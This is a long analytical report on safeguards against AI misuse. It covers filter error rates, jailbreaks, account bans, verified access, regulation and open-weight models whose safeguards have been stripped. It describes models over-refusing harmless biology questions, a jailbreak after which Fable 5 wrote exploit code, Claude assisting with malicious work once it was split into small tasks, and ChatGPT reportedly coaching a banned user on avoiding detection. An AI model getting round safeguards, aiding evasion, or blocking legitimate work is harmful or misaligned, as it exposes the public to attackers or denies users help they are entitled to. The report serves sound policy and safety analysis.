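A filter should also be judged by how many honest requests it blocks, because it could stop every attack by blocking everything. Attackers are rare, so even an accurate filter blocks many more honest requests than malicious ones. If 10 requests in a million are malicious, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will block about 10 malicious requests and about 5,000 honest ones. Only about one blocked request in 500 would come from an attacker.

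Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change that ratio, but reducing false alarms to 0.05% would leave about 500 blocked honest requests, or 50 for each attack. Cunningham and colleagues report an improvement nearly this large. Anthropic's first-generation filters refused 0.38% of real traffic, while the final system flagged 0.05% in a trial run. In a million requests, that is a drop from 3,800 blocks to 500.

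Part of the improvement may come from how the filters were arranged. In the intermediate version, a filter that uses little compute checks everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a more thorough one, which determines whether a request is blocked. The rate of false alarms depends heavily on this arrangement. If any one of three filters can block a request, and each wrongly flags a different 0.5% of honest requests, together they block 1.5%. If two filters must both flag a request to block it, the rates multiply instead. When the first flags 10% of honest requests and the second flags 0.5% of those, together they block 0.05%.

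When a simple filter passes only what it flags to a more careful one, any attack the first filter misses never reaches the second. If the first catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the pair catches only about 94%. The main benefit is that the careful filter, which needs more computing power, has far less to process. Anthropic's first generation of filters added 23% to the computing needed to run the model, which is a real obstacle for a company serving hundreds of millions of people.

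#### Why biologists notice more than most

A filter can have a low rate of false alarms overall but a high rate in one field. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests in the first example concern biology, and that all 5,000 false alarms fall among them. The filter blocks only 0.5% of honest requests overall, but it blocks half of the biology requests.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions in a small outside test by seconds0. The filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the filter flagged even the word "cancer", according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

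Most of these blocks were deliberate. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that people in other fields could use it while work on a more precise filter continued. Otherwise, the company would have had to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic also builds a "safety margin" into its filters, so they block some requests the company knows are probably harmless, in case a dangerous request looks similar.

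Anthropic loosened the filter in August, which mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or the design of molecules, so it remained unusable for professional biology research. These subjects are hard to separate from dangerous ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

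A block harms a legitimate user less if they still get an answer. Anthropic sends blocked biology questions to a weaker model, which is probably good enough for a student but may not be for a virologist who wanted the strongest one. Other services withhold the content. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher describes such refusals after the release of GPT-5.6, even for debugging code and summarising results. The researcher could not easily get the special access that OpenAI offers scientists, which seemed to be available only in the United States.

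The problem extends beyond biology. SC Media reported that users of Claude Opus 4.7 had seen its filter flag ordinary programming conversations and teaching material on computer security. Such complaints can't show how often filters err, because people seldom post about requests that went through, but they do show that mistaken flags heavily burden some of the people who could gain most from the models.

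Developers can sometimes reduce both kinds of error at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI warned before the release that Astra's extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. Better training or filters can improve the trade-off, but developers still have to choose how many honest people to block for each attacker stopped.

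### A proof that no set of guardrails is complete

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. NIST presented the argument as a proof in an announcement on 9 June 2026. The argument builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement without contradicting itself.

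Vassilev (2025) gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, using a later version of Gödel's result. The proof begins with all the prompts that some policy forbids. There are infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words.

1. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many computer programs have a length of *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Some forbidden prompts must therefore be "complex", meaning that only programs longer than *n* can output them.
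2. Suppose that a checker, which stands for any system of guardrails, could prove that a particular prompt is complex.
3. A program could then search through every possible proof until it found that one, and output the prompt. The program would be short, because the only part that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes up about log₂ *n* bits.
4. For a large enough *n*, this program would be shorter than *n*. It would have output a prompt that no program of that length can output, which is a contradiction.

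So the checker can never prove that any of these prompts is complex, although infinitely many of them are. The mathematics is respectable, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about guardrails. A filter has to decide whether a prompt is harmful, which it can do without proving anything about the length of the programs that could output it. And the policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof.

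A filter that blocks every prompt confirms the gap in Vassilev's proof, because it is finite and no prompt gets past it. Such a filter is useless, but a correct proof covering all filters would have to rule it out, for example by requiring filters to let honest requests through, and Vassilev's proof has no such requirement.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle. But he points out that there are too many possible prompts for anyone to write the list or test every prompt.

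His conclusion is probably still true of any useful filter. People can phrase a request in endless ways, and an honest person and an attacker can use the same words. The UK institute has broken every system it tested, which is better evidence for this than the proof. Anthropic also considers full protection against jailbreaks "probably impossible".

Even a correct proof of this kind would show only that a successful prompt exists, not how long an attacker would need to find one or how often attempts would succeed. A safe can be opened by guessing its code whether the code has four digits or forty, but the longer code takes far more guesses. Vassilev accepts this point and notes that the proof does not show attackers how to find a successful prompt. He recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when one fails.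 NIST quotes him as saying that the aim is to make finding new weaknesses take more resources than attackers have.

### When imperfect protection is enough

On 12 June 2026, three days after NIST published Vassilev's argument, the US government treated a reported jailbreak as a reason to restrict two models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Commerce Department cited urgent security concerns when it barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

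Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. The company had tried to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and to limit other jailbreaks to narrow tasks, while monitoring use so that it could shut down any attack that succeeded.

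Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. If so, the safeguards did fail, but the jailbreak gave attackers no uplift because they could get the same help from other models. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence. The company also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

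The dispute arose partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The rating would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a rating is more useful than asking whether a system has ever failed, because every system the UK institute examined has.

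How much protection is enough also depends on how long an attacker needs the model's help. Suppose a developer closes each jailbreak after three days, and each new one takes an expert seven hours to find. An attacker who needs a month of help would have to find ten in a row, which would take about 70 hours and risk losing the account ten times. An attacker who needs a single answer has to find only one, and the developer can't take the answer back. Imperfect filters should therefore do more to stop a long hacking campaign or research project than to keep one dangerous piece of information secret.

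Safeguards can also give defenders time to prepare before less protected models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", and it helps only if defenders use it.

The evidence that attacks are becoming harder is less clear than the 40-fold difference suggests. Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming easier relative to building and maintaining them. Their main example is research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data planted unwanted behaviour. That is a different attack from a jailbreak, so it doesn't contradict the UK institute's result.

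Automation threatens that result more directly. OpenAI already uses computers to search for jailbreaks, and the experts who broke Anthropic's intermediate version also used automated tools. An attacker with a capable AI agent may be able to do the same. If seven hours of computing can replace seven hours of an expert's time, the same filter will offer much less protection.

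## Banning accounts, checking users and screening orders

An attacker who gets past a model's training and filters still has an account, and usually a payment card, an internet address and a history of earlier requests. Developers use these traces to find people whose messages each looked harmless on their own. They also check some users before giving them a less restricted model. Companies outside the AI industry can refuse to sell attackers the materials they need.

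### Finding misuse across many conversations

An investigator can read weeks of a user's conversations together, which helps expose people who hide a project by dividing it up. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes several weapons developers who spread a project over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. In the same report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but was less consistent when the developer broke the work into small web-development tasks.

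Investigators get their leads from several places. The blocked grant application on chikungunya, for example, led Anthropic to the platform for virologists and other life scientists that had sent it. A tip from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group led the company to the radio operation in the Central African Republic.

Monitoring also requires records, and the virologists' platform reached Claude through a service that stored no conversations. Anthropic now keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, even for most business customers that had arranged for it to store nothing. It then deletes them unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Honest customers lose some privacy as a result, and some, such as hospitals and law firms, can have good reasons for wanting no record.

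Banned users can return with new accounts. Anthropic banned the operator of the virologists' platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The person who produced false news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning, and quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first.

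A ban achieves more the sooner it comes and the longer the user takes to replace the account. If an account lasts ten days and a new one takes a day to set up, the user can work about 91% of the time. If the developer bans each account after one day instead, this falls to 50%, and if each replacement also takes nine days, it falls to 10%. Identity checks can therefore help by delaying replacement, even if a determined person eventually gets around them. Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can ban the organisation's accounts together.

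Attackers don't need their own account if they steal an access key, the code that a customer's software uses to reach a model. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking political hacker rotated among stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal use. Stolen keys let attackers use computing for free and pass as legitimate customers. They also make bans harder, because disabling a key cuts off the innocent customer who owns it.

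Some users no longer need the model by the time they are banned. The rocket builders in Yemen had already made a simulation toolkit that worked offline and without Claude.

### Why the strongest models hardly appear

In Anthropic's report, its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos, appeared only in one case of illicit copying.

Stronger safeguards explain part of this. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Filters also confined the bird flu researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models. In both cases, the safeguards limited what people could get from the strongest models, but they carried on with other models.

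Restricted access explains another part. Mythos was not open to the public, and Anthropic saw no attempts to copy it. Fable was public for only a short part of the period from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, then switched it off for more than two weeks because of the government's restrictions. Several of the cases date from the spring, before anyone outside the company could have misused Fable.

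The absence of Fable cases from a report may mean little. Suppose a report describes 40 cases spread evenly over nine months, and Fable was available for two of those months and had 10% of all use during them. If attackers misused Fable at the same rate as the other models, the report would contain about 0.9 Fable cases on average, with a 41% chance of there being none.

Anthropic may also have missed some cases. Someone skilled enough to get past Fable's filters may also be skilled enough to avoid the company's investigators, and Anthropic published only its most notable findings. The report is good evidence that safeguards turned some people away from Fable, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that misuse of Fable was rare. A better measure would be the number of confirmed cases per million requests for each class of model over the same months.

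### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A developer that finds a dangerous user also has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025, almost eight months before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described what happened in a letter to Canadian ministers 16 days after the attack.

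An automated system detected the future attacker's account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Israel National News, some employees urged the company to notify the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it.

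After the ban, the attacker kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but discovered the account only after her name became public. ChatGPT had reportedly given her tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

The remaining dispute is mainly about who made the decision and why. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia sued on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province wants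 damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented an attack the following February. Police would still have needed grounds to act on violent scenarios typed into a chatbot, but they could have compared the report with whatever else they knew about her, which OpenAI could not do.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, means and time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. That judgement benefits from hindsight, but the company had begun revising its criteria "several months ago", apparently before the attack. If it had then rechecked the accounts it had banned for violent content, it might have reported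 this one in time.

#### The privacy objection

If companies reported more users to the police, they would also report many innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning serious violence. A system that flags 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users produces 450 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones. If human reviewers dismiss 95% of the false flags and keep 80% of the correct ones, they will report about 2,500 innocent people and 360 dangerous ones, or about seven innocent people for each dangerous one.

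Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do next. Quietly checking whether the user owns a gun does far less harm to an innocent person than sending armed officers to their door. Novelists write violent scenes, and people with frightening thoughts may describe them to a chatbot because they want help. Some of them will stop asking for help if they expect to be reported to the police.

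Reporting users to the local police would be dangerous in some countries, because it could help governments like those in Iran and Mali, which already use AI to watch their opponents. OpenAI promised Canada a direct contact for its police, which is easier to justify where courts can limit what the police do with a report.

### Checking who the user is

Under verified access, a developer confirms who someone is and what work they do before giving them a model that refuses less. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to this in computer security. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic was giving Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI offered several levels of access to a wider group of verified users.

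By October the two approaches looked much more alike. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and even an individual with a paid subscription can apply for the first, which includes Mythos 5.1. Many more people will have had the chance to misuse Mythos, so future threat reports will be a better test of its safeguards.

| Programme | Open to individuals | Only for approved organisations |
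|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, computer security | Defense Access | Red Team Access and Specialized Access |
| OpenAI, computer security | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| OpenAI, biology | No general route | Trusted Access, and GPT-Rosalind for eligible institutions |

Applicants to Anthropic's programme describe their security work, prove their identity and accept security rules. Anthropic normally requires them to let it keep their data so it can check for misuse. It also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For the top tier, it reviews each new organisation with the US government.

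OpenAI likewise reviews each applicant to Daybreak, its security programme, and forbids approved users to resell access or pass it on to customers. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Even after approval, the AI refuses fewer requests only once an administrator enables this option and the user selects it.

These rules exclude some of the people who find software flaws. Independent researchers can get Daybreak Blue, but GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, keeps its standard safeguards at that level. Individuals generally can't apply for Daybreak Red, which relaxes those safeguards.

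Biologists have had fewer options. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for vetted organisations, which must describe themselves and their planned work. OpenAI's *Request access* limits GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life sciences, to eligible institutions. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

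Anthropic announced in August 2026 that biology and chemistry researchers on its plan for scientists would have to use Opus-class models for now. In September, its programme for verified life scientists was still invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). By November, the company was inviting biomedical organisations to apply for access to Mythos.

#### Whether identity solves what refusal cannot

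*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) makes the strongest case for these programmes. Today's safeguards judge requests without reliable information about who is asking or why. Under the paper's proposal, a classifier sorts each answer into a category, and the system checks whether the user has permission for that category. A question about the surface proteins of a virus might require a biosafety certificate. If the user doesn't have one, the system could ask for verification, add extra logging or refuse to answer, depending on the risk.

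The scoring example used earlier for refusal training shows why checking users could work. In that example, the model should answer if fewer than about 9% of the people asking are malicious. For dangerous virology, the penalty for helping a malicious user might be 1,000 points instead of 10, which lowers the limit to about 0.1%. Anonymous users' claims to be researchers can't establish that so few of them are malicious, but checks on their employers and laboratories might.

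The word "solve" in the title is still too strong, because verifying who users are does not establish what they intend. A trained scientist at a respected laboratory can misuse access, as the FBI concluded happened in the 2001 anthrax attacks. Several biologists in Anthropic's threat report were affiliated with real institutions, so credentials alone would not have excluded them. The system also checks a user's permission only when a classifier flags an answer as dangerous, so any dangerous answer the classifier misses is given without that check.

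Verified accounts are also more valuable to thieves. If 10,000 people had accounts with reduced safeguards and criminals took over 1% of those accounts in a year, they would control 100 accounts with the access that the programme was meant to deny them. Anthropic is responding by requiring stronger sign-in methods and phasing out long-lived access keys for its security programme.

Verified access is therefore better at reducing unnecessary refusals than at stopping every attacker. A developer can keep strict filters for the public while letting verified specialists use the model, and investigators have a real name if one of them misuses it. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that trusted access, together with filters for the most dangerous material, is the only safe way to offer its models' strongest biological abilities.

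### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets past all of an AI company's safeguards may still need to buy materials such as synthetic DNA. Companies that make this DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If they find a match, they can ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and refuse the order if the answers are unsatisfactory.

Screening orders works regardless of which model the buyer used, or whether they used one at all. It also applies when the buyer tries to obtain materials, a stage that AI can't complete by itself. Active Site's trial supplied novices with their materials, so its results give little indication of how many would have obtained them from a company that checked its customers.

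Governments have been slow to require such checks. At the start of 2026, the United States had no general federal law requiring DNA companies to screen orders. A 2024 federal framework instead instructed federally funded researchers to buy from companies that did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain has published voluntary guidance, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a new biotechnology law. Screening has gaps because not every supplier takes part and no method catches everything.

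### What governments require

American federal policy on AI misuse relies mostly on cooperation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, told officials to design a voluntary arrangement for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

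The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Its testing provisions cover hacking but not biology, and they don't require developers to have any particular safeguard. Its firmest measure requires the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. That may deter criminals within reach of American courts, but it will do little to deter Russian spies.

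The order also aims to help defenders. It creates a clearing house through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Officials must also make it easier for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI security tools. These are sensible priorities, since such organisations often can't afford a large company's defences.

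The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous abilities under separate voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when the centre had a different name. The agreements give government testers access to models before and after release, but not the power to stop a release. The Commerce Department used other powers to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a reported jailbreak, ten days after the June order.

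The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models against attack, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and hacking among the risks. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers choose most of the safeguards themselves, so the law's effect will depend on how strictly the Commission judges their choices.

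New York and California also have laws on frontier models, and a bipartisan federal draft would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to a June 2026 note from the law firm Pillsbury. California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with little human oversight, and expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction. A school shooting planned with a chatbot would fall outside that definition, as would most fraud.

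Three major proposals on frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to the news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

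The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties. This would apply more clearly to an agent that breaks into a company without being told to than to one following a criminal's instructions. Unless the final text also covers harm that a user intended, victims of misuse would still have to rely on ordinary negligence claims like those over Tumbler Ridge.

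## Models whose safeguards can be removed

Account bans, identity checks and filters stop working once people can download a model's weights and run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't recall the weights. The downloaded model still has its refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can remove that training by training the model further or editing the weights directly.

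Licences offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes despite the licence terms. Users who retrain a model for an innocent purpose also sometimes accidentally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and ordinary tests may not detect the change.

### How common altered models are

In late 2025, Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards people had deliberately removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, found 12,360 entries on the site connected with removing safeguards, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. Only 3,471 were original altered models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers, and the rest were merged models and training data.

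These counts each used a different method, so they don't show that the number nearly doubled in a few months. Casper did a simple keyword search. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already counted 11,598 altered models by March 2025, using a different rule. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 carried labels of this kind in July 2026. Counting by label misses models whose makers describe them differently, while a broad search counts many copies of the same model.

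The rate of new originals is better evidence of growth because 10a Labs measured it the same way throughout. People published about 89 a month until November 2025. After that, the work required much less expertise, and people published about 338 a month.

Compressed copies make altered models hard to remove. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, stored in other people's accounts and sometimes on other sites, so they stay available if a site deletes the original. But three accounts made 52% of the copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. A site could therefore slow the spread by acting against a few busy accounts.

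Many people who use altered models may not intend harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects built on such models and judged a quarter explicitly malicious. The other three quarters could serve good or bad purposes. The true share of malicious use could be higher, since criminals have good reason not to publish their software. Casper also cites the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that people who make sexual images of children prefer openly available models, which work offline and without moderation.

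Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without safeguards was not necessarily designed for that. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available a month later. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, says that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone is a different matter.

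### The lag behind closed models

An altered model can help an attacker only as much as its underlying abilities allow. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were as good at hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

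AISI's estimate of the lag depends on the type of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu matched closed models four months older. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The estimate covers only hacking, not biology.

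Open-weight models can lag by fewer months without coming closer in ability. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months, as AISI first estimated, a model 8 months behind can handle tasks half as long as the best model can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI later estimated, a model 5.5 months behind can handle tasks about 44% as long. By this rough calculation, the gap in ability stayed about the same, but defenders had less time before open-weight models reached any given level.

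#### Kimi K3

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released as a service on 16 July 2026. The company planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. They also tested whether a model could build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The US models' average score on the browser test in the table comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

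| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, system safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Score on the browser flaws | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Browser flaws exploited at the most severe level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models, but it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to establish Kimi K3's success rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. If it is 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

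The lag therefore depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3 completed this network attack only three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, but it was further behind on completing the attack reliably.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work during the tests. The testers had switched off the American models' system safeguards to measure their full abilities, but ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on. The table therefore compares the models' abilities rather than how much help an attacker would get from each. Someone who could not get past an American model's safeguards might get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is less capable.

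The network was also easier to attack than many real ones because it had a deliberate way in, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only a selection of their usual tests, and they call the results preliminary.

Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than at general tasks, and The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's Fable, as a US government adviser has alleged. Fable's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so those answers would include few examples of how to carry them out. If this is right, filters on a closed model also limit the hacking ability of models trained on its answers. But the accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may have given hacking less attention than general programming.

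#### GLM-5.3

The next leading open-weight model came much closer. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested both models for Anthropic (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, however, Anthropic had released closed models stronger than Mythos Preview.

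In Anthropic's simulations, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells closed models, so it benefits from this conclusion. But AISI and CAISI had also found in their tests that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop offensive work.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of traced attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of disasters, but it isn't strong evidence that attackers aren't using the model. The developer and the victim may never learn that an attacker used it, and attackers may need more than a month to build a new model into their operations.

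### Time for defenders to prepare

The lag also gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But these discoveries protect users only once the software's makers fix the flaws and customers install the fixes.

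Suppose a maker needs two months to find and fix a flaw, and a hospital takes another four to install the update. If open-weight models are eight months behind the leading models, the hospital installs the update two months before attackers can download a model able to exploit the flaw. If they are five months behind, attackers have a month under the same schedule to exploit the flaw with a downloaded model.

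Open-weight developers can catch up with closed models faster by copying their answers. A thief who published a closed model's weights would end the lag immediately. A model that costs less to run also lets attackers make more attempts for the same money. AISI found that a long simulated attack cost a little over half as much with GLM-5.2 as with the closed models it resembled.

Defenders can also lose time if they get access to a model late. A developer that offers its strongest model to only a few dozen organisations reduces the opportunities for misuse, but everyone else has to wait for those organisations to find and fix flaws. This works well for flaws in widely used software but does little to fix weaknesses in a hospital's own passwords and network settings.

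### Removing dangerous data before training

Removing a model's refusals can't expose dangerous information the model never learned. Filtering such material out of the training data is therefore the main hope for making open-weight models safe, and some developers have cited it to justify publishing their weights.

Early results from filtering training data were encouraging but limited. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data for Anthropic models. On questions about harmful abilities, the models' advantage over random guessing fell by 33%, while their useful abilities remained. To use invented scores, if guessing got 25% of the questions right and the original model got 55%, the filtered model would get about 45%, keeping two thirds of its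 advantage.

*Deep Ignorance* also tested whether people could put the knowledge back. Casper, one of its co-authors, said in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Casper was more cautious in the later talk that gave the figure of 7,000 altered models. Filtering had made models about ten times as hard to retrain for harm as earlier methods had, but Casper called this a proof of concept and said that filtering data accurately on a large scale was still very difficult.

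#### The test on protein models

In October 2026, AISI published a stricter test on protein language models. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as chatbots learn from text, and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Scientists use them to design medicines, but the models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Their developers usually publish the weights. The models are also small, so retraining them takes less computing.

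In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in their data. They compared how well the models filled in missing parts of proteins, predicted the effects of mutations, and predicted which distant parts of a protein touch each other.

Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, and had almost no effect on other proteins. From the smallest models to the largest, the unfiltered ones improved by 0.196 at predicting viral mutations, on a scale where 1 means that a model ranks the mutations exactly as laboratory measurements do. The filtered ones improved by only 0.071, so filtering prevented about two thirds of the improvement that would otherwise have come with size. For non-viral proteins, both improved by about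 0.23.

The average hides large differences between viruses, with most of the loss in one family, the retroviruses. In the largest filtered model, retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. A developer who reports only the average could therefore overstate the protection against the viruses that worry biosecurity experts most.

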